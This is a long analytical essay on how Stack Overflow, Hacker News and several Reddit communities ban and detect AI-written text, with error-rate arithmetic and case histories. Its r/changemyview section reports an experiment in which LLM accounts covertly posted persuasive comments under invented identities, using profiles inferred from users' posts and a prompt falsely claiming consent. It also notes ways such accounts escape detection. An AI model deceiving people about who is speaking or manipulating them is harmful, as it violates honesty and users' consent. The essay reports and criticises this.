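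That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that each suspended user posted three generated answers, although one was enough for a suspension. If each of the 110 suspended users had posted only one, the total would be 110, close to the company's estimate. That estimate may also have been too low, because somebody who edits a generated answer in the answer box leaves more drafts than somebody who only pastes it. The company conceded that people might have changed their behaviour in a way that hid their use of ChatGPT, but it saw little evidence of this.

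The company had also compared its draft measure with the number of actions moderators took soon after ChatGPT's release, and the two matched. If the measure was sound, moderators were removing about the right number of answers at the start, though they may have removed some of the wrong ones.

The company's main worry was that it was driving away real contributors. The number of frequent answerers had fallen by 42% since ChatGPT's release, and the company calculated that suspensions could account for a fall of about 2.2% a week, close to the actual 2.4%. But suspending people who had pasted answers from ChatGPT would reduce the count just as much, so the match doesn't show that the suspensions were wrong.

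Appeals gave the company another reason to doubt the moderators. Staff could nearly always verify why moderators had suspended someone, but often could not when the reason was AI use. This is good evidence that moderators had left too little for anyone else to check. It is weaker evidence that the suspensions were wrong, because the negotiators later discovered that internal guidance had told staff almost never to contact moderators about their decisions. Moderators pointed out that the company had not identified any confirmed wrongful suspensions. The company had already said it knew of no way to tell which suspensions were mistakes.

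The most sensitive figures compared suspensions by country. Relative to their share of participation, users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for ChatGPT use as expected, users in Bangladesh 2.7 times, and users in the United States 0.6 times. The company attributed this to detectors that misjudge non-native English. Critics replied that people in some countries may have used ChatGPT more. Stack Overflow's 2023 survey gave them some support, since 83.6% of respondents in India used AI tools or planned to. The company could have partly separated the two explanations by comparing how often detectors wrongly flagged answers from each country written before ChatGPT's release.

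### The strike

Moderators began organising on a private Discord server on 1 June and announced a strike in an open letter on 5 June. They wrote that the company had in effect forbidden them to remove generated answers, overridden communities' own rules, and given them instructions that differed from the public ones. According to Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow moderators strike over limited authority to remove AI-generated content*, 15 of Stack Overflow's 24 moderators took part. Other users stopped answering, voting and flagging, and volunteers switched off SmokeDetector, a program they ran to find spam.

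Wu and colleagues argue, from 2,070 public messages and 14 interviews, that ChatGPT set off the strike but was not its only cause. Many members had distrusted the company since 2019, when it removed a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning. In 2023 it also paused publication of the downloadable archive of the sites' content. One former moderator thought the same AI problem would not have led to a strike in 2015. The interviews were mostly with long-standing members, more than a year after the strike, which may exaggerate the role of old quarrels. But the strikers' letter also protested other changes the company was imposing, so a more accurate detector would not have settled the dispute.

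Three elected representatives of the strikers and three company representatives negotiated for several weeks. They announced an agreement on 2 August. Moderators voted 50 to 0 to end the strike, and the organisers ended it on 7 August.

### One strong sign or several weak ones

Under the agreement, moderators may remove an answer if they find one strong sign of AI use, meaning one that practically never occurs in human writing, or several weak signs, which are common in generated text but less certain evidence of it. Moderators first warn the author and then impose longer suspensions if the author continues. When Stack Exchange withdrew the May instruction, it said that moderators need not submit their reasons each time but must be able to name the signs they used if staff ask. Its vice-president of community, Philippe Beaudette, apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism.

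A rough calculation shows how many weak signs it takes to justify a suspension. If 2.5% of answers are generated, the odds are 39 to 1 that a given answer is human. Suppose each weak sign is ten times as common in generated answers as in human ones. After one sign, the odds are still about 4 to 1 that a person wrote the answer. After two, they are 2.6 to 1 that a model did, after three 26 to 1, and after four 256 to 1. Keeping wrongful suspensions to the company's one in 50 requires odds of 49 to 1, so moderators need four signs. Three might still justify deleting an answer, which does the author less harm.

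The odds multiply like this only if the signs are independent. Polished grammar, tidy lists and a high detector score are nearly one sign counted three times, and a person who naturally writes that way will show all of them. Posting speed adds separate information. The number of drafts would too, and one user asked why the company hadn't shared it with moderators. The company had said that draft counts could not identify individual generated answers, since many honest people write elsewhere and paste, but they could still serve as one weak sign among several.

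A working group of moderators, staff and experienced users took over the list and began testing each proposed sign for accuracy. The company also started an experiment to measure how well moderators recognise generated text, a figure that had been missing since the dispute began. Such a test can mix answers from before ChatGPT with newly generated ones, so that the researchers know which are which.

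At the moderators' request, the company keeps the signs of generated text secret so that people can't evade them. Stack Exchange also keeps its tests for voting fraud secret. As a result, accused users cannot see or answer the evidence against them and must trust staff to check the moderator's reasons.

### The ban in 2026

The ban was announced as temporary but was still in force on 29 July 2026. It covers everything people post except their profile text, and it forbids using AI to write or reword answers. Rewording is much harder to prove because the author knows the subject and may have spent an hour on the answer, so the author's posting speed and earlier posts would give moderators little evidence.

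The published penalties are now milder than the 30-day suspensions of 2023. According to Stack Overflow's *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, moderators will probably delete a generated answer, and its author will lose the reputation it earned. The author may also receive a warning, or a suspension for repeated offences.

Enforcement now also includes notices about the ban. Moderators' data had shown that many of the people they warned or suspended did not know about it, so the agreement called for a notice in the answer box. Stack Exchange (2024) tested a banner on Stack Overflow and found that users flagged fewer answers as generated, while the number of answers posted did not change significantly. Some people may just have become better at hiding their use of AI. Even so, the site can show the notice without evidence that someone used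 AI, because showing it is not an accusation.

Stack Overflow still justifies the ban partly by the 2022 complaint that generated answers are too often wrong, a reason that has weakened as models have improved. If that were the only reason, moderators could judge answers without considering how they were produced, as the company suggested in May 2023, though experts would have to read every suspicious answer. But the site also tells users that readers expect answers from people, and that anyone who wanted an AI's answer may already have asked for one, as DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reports. These reasons apply even to correct generated answers, so moderators who enforce the ban need evidence of how the author produced the text.

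## Hacker News's rule against generated and AI-edited comments

Like Stack Overflow, the technology forum Hacker News forbids both text that an LLM wrote and text that an LLM reworded. Its guidelines read: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." The forum added these sentences in March 2026, but its moderators had already enforced an unwritten ban on generated comments for years. They have explained their reasoning publicly, usually in replies to individual members.

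### From custom to written rule

In August 2025 dang wrote that Hacker News had never allowed bots or generated comments, apart from the account that posts its hiring threads. He was reluctant to add this to the guidelines because it arguably followed from what they already said, the area was still fuzzy and changing fast, and members were dealing with the problem well. He added that the guidelines had never been a complete list of what the site forbids.

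In about June 2024, when the rule was still unwritten, the moderator dang listed five of one user's comments, asked them to stop posting that way, and added that their earlier comments looked fine. He objected that generated comments are too generic to start an interesting conversation. He also objected to summaries written by people, because he wanted members to look at the articles themselves. A moderator can enforce a standard against generic comments and summaries by reading them, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

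In December 2025, a user asked in an *Ask HN* post whether the guidelines should forbid replies like "I asked Gemini, and Gemini said". These are the easiest to identify because the commenter names the source. The rule that followed three months later also covers commenters who don't disclose their use of AI.

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that owns the site, had once before written down something the guidelines already implied. Its *New Hacker News Guideline* explained that the rules had always excluded gratuitous negativity, but that it was still enough of a problem to make this "a clarification worth making". About a day after usefulposter submitted the AI rule as *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, the thread had 4,102 points and 1,582 comments. Points are upvotes, so the total doesn't show how many members wanted the exact wording,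 and some replies objected to "AI-edited".

### Flags, software and precedent

Enforcement began with readers, whom dang asked in March 2023 to flag suspected generated comments and email the moderators. He said such comments were not always easy to identify, but thought it was still possible when an account posted them habitually. By February 2025 dang, who had just misjudged a case himself, was telling members that they could downvote or flag such comments, but that publicly accusing the author was "more of a grey area".

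An exchange in July 2026 shows why accusations of AI writing are a problem. A member called grayclhn wrote a reply about reviewing colleagues' documents, then said the comment they had answered was clearly AI-written. Its author, westurner, denied it, and nobody else in the thread could settle the matter. dang called this sort of accusation undecidable because the moderators don't have the information to tell whether the community is correctly defending itself or someone is making a false attack, which the site tells people not to do.

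Hacker News now uses software as well as readers' judgment to identify generated comments. In the same thread, a member complained that thoughtful comments were disappearing although they broke no guideline. dang answered that the site's software had probably killed many of them after classifying them as generated. A killed comment is visible only to readers who have chosen to see dead ones. Some weeks earlier, dang had told one user that the same had happened to several of their posts. He said it was impossible to know for sure, but that the site was "getting inundated", its members felt strongly, and the moderators had no choice but to use imperfect measures.

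Hacker News therefore acts on automatic verdicts, and people correct them afterwards. Members can vouch for a dead comment to help bring it back, or email the moderators. One regular, defrost, said the moderators had restored comments after such emails, and that dang had also told defrost that one comment defrost had vouched for was generated. dang gave no error rate for the software. The tests described earlier suggest that detectors are weak on short texts, so the software must be killing some comments written without any help from an LLM.

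When dang looked into similar cases with the users concerned, he usually found that they were using a tool, such as a grammar checker, that they didn't think of as AI editing. In the cases he traced, then, the software had apparently detected real editing, but users may not know they are breaking the rule. These cases also show the limits of judging by an account's history. A member who runs every comment through the same grammar checker will leave the same traces in all of them. Twenty flagged comments would be good evidence that an LLM had processed the text, but they wouldn't show whether it had moved commas or written the argument.

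For the rest, moderators rely on judgement and precedent. dang answers borderline cases in public and links to his old answers when similar cases come up. The results aren't uniform, and he says he and his fellow moderator tomhow sometimes disagree.

In July 2026, an *Ask HN* post proposed a flag for AI-generated articles. In reply, dang said that the site had a rule for its own text but that how to enforce it was "a separate question". He expected to add a step asking people why they were flagging something, with AI as one reason alongside spam, off-topic and mean. Asked what this would achieve, he suggested that many flags for the same reason would be a more precise signal than flags in general, but said the argument looked weaker once he had written it out.

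His doubt seems right. Stated reasons would usefully show moderators what readers suspected, but they wouldn't make readers any better at recognising generated text. They also wouldn't provide much independent confirmation of the software's result, because readers and software rely on the same wording. The plan also raised the question of whether members may flag an article merely for being generated, which dang could not yet answer. The rule covers comments, and the site had no equivalent for linked articles.

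### Four edits and one finished text

Suppose a Hacker News member types "The tread on the hanger is striped, so the bolt wont hold," then corrects it to "The thread on the hanger is stripped, so the bolt won't hold." The writer could have found the errors by rereading the sentence, using a dictionary, asking a friend or asking ChatGPT. The corrected sentence is identical in all four cases, but only using ChatGPT breaks the rule as worded. A detector that reads only the finished text must classify all four the same way. The limit on detection that Sadasivan and colleagues proved depends on how much human and machine writing overlap, and here they overlap completely.

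Asking an LLM for synonyms is harder to classify, even for somebody who watched the comment being written. The user edanm asked in the March thread whether it counted. If the writer asks for a better word than "worn" and then types "stripped", the LLM has supplied one word without receiving the rest of the comment. If the writer pastes in the whole sentence and asks for a better verb, the LLM has arguably edited the comment. The posted comment is again identical in both cases, and a thesaurus could have supplied the same word.

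A member who writes a comment in Portuguese and has an LLM translate it contributes all of the ideas but none of the English words, which makes translation the heaviest possible edit to the wording. LessWrong recommends LLM translation to people who aren't fluent in English, as long as the translation is literal, while the Hacker News rule, read literally, seems to forbid it. A long translation may well carry traces of the LLM, but even a perfect detector of LLM wording could not distinguish a faithful translation from an opinion that the LLM made up.

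The clause on AI-edited comments most obviously targets paragraphs rewritten by an LLM, which are also the edits readers are most likely to notice. But an LLM can produce much the same paragraph by polishing a careful 150-word argument or by expanding a ten-word prompt.

Forums could tolerate small AI edits and ban larger ones, but older detectors were no help in enforcing such a rule. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had five LLMs polish 300 human texts to varying degrees and ran twelve detectors on the results. One detector, GLTR, flagged 6.8% of the untouched texts but 40.9% of those with "extremely minor" changes by GPT-4o. In a published example, these were mostly changes to commas, capital letters and the punctuation around film titles. Another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged 10.1% of texts when the LLM was told to change 1% of the words and 9.6% when it was told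 to change 75%.

Newer tools do better because they are trained on edited text. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) showed that software can distinguish edited text from both human and fully generated text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) tested EditLens on human documents that LLMs had edited. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of untouched texts, the larger version of EditLens caught 91% of the edited ones. At those rates, if one comment in ten were AI-edited, a third of its flags would be wrong. The share would probably be higher on a real forum, because the test used long English texts and the prompts asked the LLMs to change at least 30% of each. Simple measures of style, such as variety of vocabulary, were much worse at separating edited from human text, because the edited versions stayed close to their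 originals.

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, went further and estimated two things for each text: scope, the share of words that an LLM affected, and intensity, how much it changed those words on average. Multiplying them gives an overall score,

S = Q × M,

where Q is scope and M is intensity. An LLM that lightly adjusts 60% of a comment's words at an intensity of 0.2 gives a score of 0.12. So does one that largely replaces 15% of the words at an intensity of 0.8. The first comment might have had a grammar check, while in the second the LLM might have written the one sentence that mattered. A forum that set its limit at 0.1 would treat them alike.

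The software can report Q and M separately, which helps, and it handled ordinary revision well. In 86 sets of essays, the average score was 0.011 after human redrafting and 0.594 for AI-edited versions of the same essays. The low score after human redrafting may not hold for every kind of editor, since professional human editing did shift detectors' scores in the tests by Park and colleagues. Light correction barely moved the score, so the software can hardly detect the edits that members most often ask to have exempted. Bao and colleagues warn against using their tool as the only basis for serious decisions about a person, since its estimates do not prove who wrote a text.

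### The objections, and the moderators' answer

According to dang, the rule covers editing to protect members who run a comment through ChatGPT to fix their grammar and don't realise how badly readers will react. He had seen many people flamed for it, and worried especially about those who were nervous about their English. On this reasoning, undetectable edits matter little, because readers won't attack a writer if they can't tell that an LLM corrected "striped". The clause makes sense as advice about edits that readers notice, although its wording covers every edit.

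Critics replied that the rule harms the same people. The user edanm considered AI editing especially valuable to non-native speakers. dang had argued in 2025 that Hacker News would be better off with what such members originally wrote, that they "nearly always do just fine", and that the site wanted their own voice. One member supported him in the March thread, reporting that colleagues and professors tolerated mistakes but not generated text. Another, from a culture where people speak more directly, had used an LLM's feedback to soften comments because blunt ones drew downvotes. dang's answer doesn't address the downvotes that person received for writing in their own voice. He also assumed that members can write some English.

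Others objected that a forum should judge comments by their content, not their origin. *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN* calls judging an argument by its source a genetic fallacy, and compares AI editing to using a thesaurus, Grammarly or a friend who proofreads. The post, which introduces its list with "Here are key arguments against this policy", reads much like a chatbot's answer, though under its own principle that would not be a reason to dismiss it.

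The principle works for a proof or a piece of code, which readers can check for themselves, but it works badly for a claim like "we ran this database for three years and regretted it", which is worth reading only if it is true. In July 2026 grayclhn gave another reason to care about origin, which is that reviewers of an AI-written document can't tell whether a mistake shows that the author misunderstood or only that the author didn't proofread, so they don't know what to discuss. Both points count strongly against generated comments but much less against edited ones, because a person who ran the database still has that experience after an LLM edits their account.

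Readers seem to make a similar distinction. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), most responses became more negative after readers learned that AI had contributed to a text, but 38.6% stayed neutral or improved. These milder reactions were most common when AI had contributed less than half of the text and the text described or argued something rather than interacting with someone personally. Hacker News comments often do both, because they argue a point while replying to a particular person.

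The moderator dang replied to all of this that the clause, like most of the site's rules, needs caution and care. He wrote that Hacker News follows the spirit of its rules and that its moderators deliberately resist making them precise. Kim_Bruning, a member who had come close to being such a case, thanked him and tomhow for the care they had taken. This approach is reasonable for a site with two attentive moderators. It is harder to reconcile with software that kills comments before either of them has looked, because a classifier applies the same threshold to everyone, including people who are nervous about their English.

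### What the rule does without proof

A rule can change what people do even if nobody can check whether they obey it. Many of the people dang dealt with had no idea that their grammar checker counted as AI editing, and such members can stop once told. Reports of generated answers fell after Stack Exchange added its banner, which is some evidence that telling people helps. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of AI-generated support in online health communities, also recommends making unspoken expectations explicit, to raise members' awareness and help moderators, but it did not measure the effect of a written rule.

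When a written rule persuades many authors to stop posting generated or AI-edited comments, the forum is better off. But because a smaller share of comments now break the rule, a larger share of the software's flags are wrong. The forum should therefore trust accusations less as compliance rises.

A written rule also gives moderators something to cite when they remove a comment. dang said the site lists rules mainly so that moderators have a basis for explaining how the site is meant to be used. An author who asks why a comment was removed can then read a rule that existed before they posted. But the rule doesn't help moderators determine whether the author used an LLM, and an author who denies it has no way to prove they didn't.

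The rule puts members who comply at a disadvantage, because someone who gives up a useful grammar tool will compete for attention with people who kept theirs and edit more carefully. BeetleB, who uses an LLM to catch typing lapses but retypes everything by hand, argued in the March thread that harmless uses are invisible by design, so the bad comments people notice may be a small minority of AI-assisted ones. If so, a strict reading of the rule mostly restricts people who were doing no damage.

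Hacker News has a norm against generated articles but no rule. By dang's account, most members don't want to read them, or at least discount them, and treat a text as low-status once it sounds like an LLM. He keeps a page of members' complaints to send to authors who ask why people flagged their work. He suggested that authors can avoid the stigma by writing the article themselves, which is good advice for people who have been pasting in a chatbot's text but doesn't help those whose own prose happens to resemble it.

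## Three Reddit communities that restrict AI content: r/changemyview, r/AskHistorians and r/opensource

Many Reddit communities have adopted rules like Hacker News's, and volunteers have to enforce them. According to *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), 4% of the communities on Reddit's public list had a rule about AI in the summer of 2023, but 20% of the largest communities (the top 1% by subscribers) did. In *AI Rules?* (2024), Lloyd and Naaman collected the rules of more than 300,000 communities and found that the number with AI rules had more than doubled in a year. These rules often concerned images, and they were more common in communities about art or celebrities and less common in support communities.

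A community that bans machine-written text can't easily tell how often people break the ban. r/changemyview learned of one large violation because the people responsible admitted it.

### The University of Zurich experiment

Users of r/changemyview post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The community has about 3.8 million members and forbids bots and undisclosed AI-generated comments. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich deliberately broke that rule to test whether LLMs could change people's minds when nobody knew an LLM was involved.

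Their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. Software picked new posts and assigned each at random to one of three conditions. In the personalised condition, an LLM read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For each post, the system produced 16 candidate replies, and another LLM compared them in a knockout tournament. One of the researchers' accounts posted the winner, usually about 15 minutes after the original post. The researchers said they had read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was harmless.

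| Condition | Source of the reply | Replies that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | LLMs that saw only the post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | LLMs that also saw the guessed profile | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | GPT-4o, fine-tuned on past comments that had won deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human members | Direct replies to posts | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The intervals for the generic and personalised replies overlap almost completely, so profiling people without their consent gave the researchers little or no measurable benefit. The human average is also easy to beat because it includes careless replies. The researchers therefore compared the LLMs with individual members who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and the personalised replies did better than 99% of those members.

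The draft analyzes only 478 of the 1,061 posts because the researchers left out deleted ones, which could have made the LLMs look more persuasive than they were. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments over the whole experiment, or 7.7%, which is still nearly three times the human rate. A delta only records that somebody publicly conceded a point, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether the change of mind lasted.

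The accounts also posted under invented identities and experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. In 43% of them the supposed author claimed an identity or personal experience, and 46% referred to the identity of the person addressed or of a group. The released comments aren't labelled by condition, so outsiders can't work out how much the inventions contributed to the persuasion.

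### How the experiment came to light

Reddit's systems stopped most of the accounts early without identifying what they were. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers tried to launch 34 accounts, and 21 of them were shadow-banned within two weeks. A shadow ban hides an account's posts from other people but lets the account keep reading. The researchers said the remaining 13 accounts averaged 10 to 15 posts a day. That must be the total for all 13, because at ten a day each they would have posted more than 15,000 comments. Members of r/changemyview post about 7,000 times a day, so the experiment supplied roughly one comment in 500.

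According to the draft, no member suggested that AI had written the comments. Some may have had doubts and kept them to themselves or told only the moderators, but nothing they did stopped the 13 accounts. The moderators learned of the experiment on 17 March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them after it had ended. The moderators told members on 26 April.

These accounts should have been easy for software to detect. The median comment was 226 words long, and each surviving account posted well over a hundred comments, all machine-written, so a detector could have pooled evidence across them, as Chakraborty and colleagues suggested. But someone would have had to suspect the accounts first, or else scan every member's history and deal with the false positives.

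### The reactions

The moderators said they would have refused if the researchers had asked. They complained to the university and asked it to block publication, arguing that publishing would encourage other researchers to experiment on people without consent. They had helped researchers before, and they pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the community's discussions without deceiving anyone. The researchers answered that asking for consent would have made the study useless, because people behave differently when they know they are in a study. They admitted breaking the rule and apologised, at first while defending their decision and later without reservation.

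The researchers' argument may explain why they didn't tell members, but it can't excuse the prompt they gave to the profiling LLM, which falsely stated that the Reddit users had given informed consent and donated their data. The prompt appears in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned all the accounts and prepared legal demands. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, a spokesperson said Reddit had also improved its automated detection.

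The university first said that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, according to a reply that the moderators published and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes. Within days, it announced that the researchers had decided not to publish, and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult communities beforehand. The draft said the committee had approved the study. By the university's account, the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had begun the experiment only after leaving in September 2024 (*How a fake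 news study tested ethical research boundaries*).

Casey Fiesler, who led the 2018 study of Reddit's rules, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could do its work without that trust.

### How well people recognise AI-written text

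Members of r/changemyview were probably no worse than most people at spotting machine-written text. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people a Reddit post with two conversations below it, one real and one written by an LLM, and asked which was human. Participants were right 61% of the time. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama 3 (56%), so someone who wants to go unnoticed can choose a model that is harder to detect. The LLMs were told only to behave like Reddit users, and a more elaborate prompt might have fooled more people.

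Being right 61% of the time in a choice between two is the same as an AUROC of 0.61. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) cites an estimate that about 5% of Reddit's content is machine-generated. Suppose a reader with this ability judges 100,000 comments and is cautious enough to accuse only 5% of the human writers. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the reader would catch about 530 of the 5,000 generated comments and wrongly accuse 4,750 people, so about nine in ten accusations would be false.

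Participants most often cited style to explain their choices. They thought the LLM's text was too polite, formal or polished, lacked sarcasm and explained too much. The researchers analysed only the explanations of the 58 people who got at least 80% right, assuming these people knew what to look for. But each participant judged only about six pairs. If everyone had the same 61% chance on every pair, about 50 of the 203 would have got five or six right by luck. Most of the 58 may therefore have been lucky rather than skilled, which is a reason to doubt their list of cues.

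Some people do seem to be expert at recognizing AI-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an LLM had written each one. Those who often used LLMs for writing were very good at this without any training. The majority vote of five of them was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. They beat most of the detectors in the test, even on text that had been paraphrased to hide its origin. They relied mostly on particular words but also noticed subtler features that software has trouble measuring.

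Majority voting alone can't explain this. Five independent people who were each right 61% of the time would reach the right majority verdict only 70% of the time, so the frequent users must have been much better individually. A forum that has to judge authorship should probably choose moderators who use LLMs heavily, although they may be the people least inclined to volunteer to enforce a ban. The test also used whole articles, and a comment gives an expert much less text in which to spot an LLM's favourite phrases. The LLMs in the test date from 2024, and readers have to keep learning the habits of new ones.

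The votes also need to be independent, because in a comment thread the first person to write "this is AI" influences later readers. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines r/RealOrAI, where members respond to each other's reasoning about suspicious media. Discussion can bring out a clue that most people missed, but it can also lead the group to agree on one person's wrong guess.

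Moderators of communities that restrict AI content know they miss some of it. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* is based on interviews with 15 of these moderators, and its title is a remark by one of them.

### Real historians under suspicion at r/AskHistorians

Gilbert also moderates r/AskHistorians. In her September 2026 article, she explains that the subreddit's moderators used to judge only expertise but now must also judge whether the writer is human.

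The r/AskHistorians moderators also have a strong reason to act quickly, before they are sure an answer is AI-generated. Reddit's voting rewards early comments, but a good answer about history takes a long time to write. The moderators have always removed jokes, links and short answers to leave room for good ones. A generated answer can appear within a minute of the question, and if it stays up for a day while moderators investigate, it will have collected the votes and attention that a historian's answer should have had.

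Moderators can remove a shallow generated answer under the old rule without deciding who wrote it, so authorship matters mainly for answers that look good. Bouleimen and colleagues' participants listed formality, polish, long explanations and a lack of slang as cues for AI writing, but good r/AskHistorians answers often have these features too. This probably helps explain why, according to Gilbert, members increasingly accuse each other of using AI and usually accuse the wrong people. The community does have AI bots, but they are rarely the ones accused. The accused are often people with real expertise, and one was a famous historian who had taken part for years.

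Gilbert adds that the accused are often people learning English, especially in former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities. Schools in many of those countries teach formal written English, which readers may mistake for a chatbot's. Some disabled people use dictation or other writing aids that change their prose. Whatever the cause, the same members can expect repeated accusations from readers and repeated flags from detectors.

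The moderators delete all public accusations, whereas Hacker News only discourages them. This spares the accused a public argument that nobody can settle, but the moderators still have to decide for themselves, and they make mistakes too. Gilbert writes that they have sometimes banned real people they took for bots, and have wrongly told people that they had used AI.

Even careful moderators would regularly accuse human writers of using AI. Suppose they check 1,000 good answers, 50 of them generated. If they recognise 80% of the generated answers and misjudge only 2% of the human ones, they will act against 40 generated answers and 19 human ones, so about a third of their accusations will be false. A large entertainment forum could withstand losing the wrongly accused writers, but r/AskHistorians depends on the few people who can write such answers, and Gilbert has watched some of them withdraw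 after a false accusation.

r/AskHistorians sets out its AI policy alongside its rules on plagiarism and integrity. The policy allows some uses of AI and lets people appeal. Allowing some use probably makes appeals more honest, because an author who used a permitted tool can say so without admitting to breaking a rule. A historian who appeals may also have notes, sources and years of earlier answers to show. A newcomer has fewer of these, and answering a moderator's follow-up question proves less than it once did, because an impostor can get an answer from a chatbot. Appeals also don't help someone who is too upset to make one and leaves.

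### r/opensource bans AI projects

In late October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource, a community for software whose code anyone may use and change, banned projects that use AI, projects that AI made and projects "intended for AI" (Zorz, 2026, *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*). When someone asked how they would distinguish a project written by AI from one whose author had an LLM check for bugs, Wolvereness, the moderator who announced the rules, replied that there was no "objective" way to implement the policy. Moderators decide what to remove at their own discretion. More than a dozen commenters asked whether the ban covered the Linux kernel, a famous open-source project, because its creator uses AI in his work on it.

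The moderators added conditions that are easier to check. A project must be at least a year old and actively maintained, with an open-source licence, an existing community and "subjectively 3+" contributors. The person posting needs a Reddit account at least a year old and "significant Reddit contributions". Registered nonprofits can get approval to skip the minimums. Anyone else who tries to post and then asks for an exception gets a permanent ban. The moderators estimated that they would otherwise get 20 such requests a day, taking up 100 minutes of volunteers' time at five minutes each.

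One member, bikes-n-math, has maintained a software package for nine years without using AI, and it has more than 300 stars on GitHub. The package no longer qualifies because bikes-n-math is its only contributor.

The r/opensource moderators also told people who don't speak English to find another community. *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English* (Velasco, 2026) quotes their explanation that they "cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI-translated" text and that authors who don't know English can't check the translation. Both points are reasonable, but LessWrong accepts that risk and recommends translation instead. Another r/opensource moderator, ssddanbrown, publicly disagreed with the language rule and its wording, and had learned of the changes only from moderation notifications.

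### The cost of using stand-ins for authorship

Moderators can use a project's number of contributors or an account's age as a proxy for something they can't see. Like any other test, a proxy has a recall and a false-positive rate. Suppose that 60 of every 100 submitted projects are AI-made, and that 90% of those have fewer than three contributors, as do half of the other 40. A rule requiring at least three contributors would block 54 AI-made projects and 20 that people wrote themselves. The odds that a project is AI-made are 1.5 to 1 among all submissions and 2.7 to 1 among the blocked ones, an increase by a factor of only 1.8. In the rough calculation for Stack Overflow, even a weak sign raised the odds by a factor of ten.

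A minimum of three contributors also excludes every solo developer on every attempt, however good their code is. Even a detector that wrongly flagged half of all human projects would let a solo developer through on some attempts. Less honest developers can get around the minimum by asking two friends to make trivial changes or by opening two more accounts.

Some stand-ins also become less reliable over time. An AI-made project that fails the one-year test today will pass it next October if its author keeps it going. Age and size will also be weaker evidence of how people wrote the code as more established projects adopt AI tools. The questions about Linux suggest this is already happening.

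Stand-ins have an advantage over judging authorship because moderators don't have to accuse anyone of lying. The r/opensource moderators turned bikes-n-math away for a reason that both sides can verify, while the historian on r/AskHistorians had to answer an accusation of deceiving readers. The rule against asking for exceptions undoes much of this advantage, because it punishes people for pointing out a mistake. It also removes the moderators' best chance of learning how many projects like bikes-n-math's they are losing.

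A condition causes less trouble when it measures something the community wants anyway. If the moderators are tired of projects that somebody generates in an afternoon and abandons within a week, it is sensible to require a year of active maintenance from every project. They could defend that rule without mentioning AI, and a package maintained for nine years would easily pass.

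## Reddit's checks on accounts instead of wording

The r/opensource moderators judge a project by a few indirect signs that anyone can look up. Reddit, the company, also uses indirect signs to find spam and bots, but its software combines many of them, and the company keeps most of them secret. The signs can include an account's age, the network and device it connects from, how fast it posts, how people vote on its posts, and which other accounts behave the same way.

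These signals are harder to change than wording. A spammer can have an LLM reword an advertisement in seconds, but giving 500 accounts separate histories, devices and habits takes time and money. The signals also work for comments of any length. "M10 x 1, and yes" is too short for an AI-text detector to assess, but the account that posted it may have years of history.

### One spam decision from 2021

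Reddit once accidentally exposed some of its filter's signals. In *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals*, lyra (2026) describes moderating a few small communities in 2021 through a third-party app. The app normally showed only the word "Auto" when Reddit's own filter removed something, but for about an hour it showed the filter's internal record instead, and lyra took screenshots.

In lyra's example, a system named "spamurai" removed a comment as potential spam from an "unproved user". The table shows what the record contained. The purposes in the right-hand column are likely but unconfirmed, because lyra could only speculate about how the system worked.

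| Kind of signal | What the record contained | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A spam score of 0.73 | To measure how much the wording resembles spam |
| Account age | 0.06 days, or about an hour and a half | To identify accounts with no history |
| Other users' reactions | −1 karma and four reports | To use readers' judgement |
| Place in the community | "Guest" | To tell outsiders from regulars |
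| Network | A home internet provider, not a hosting company | To spot bots that run on rented servers |
| Email | A Gmail address | To spot throwaway addresses |
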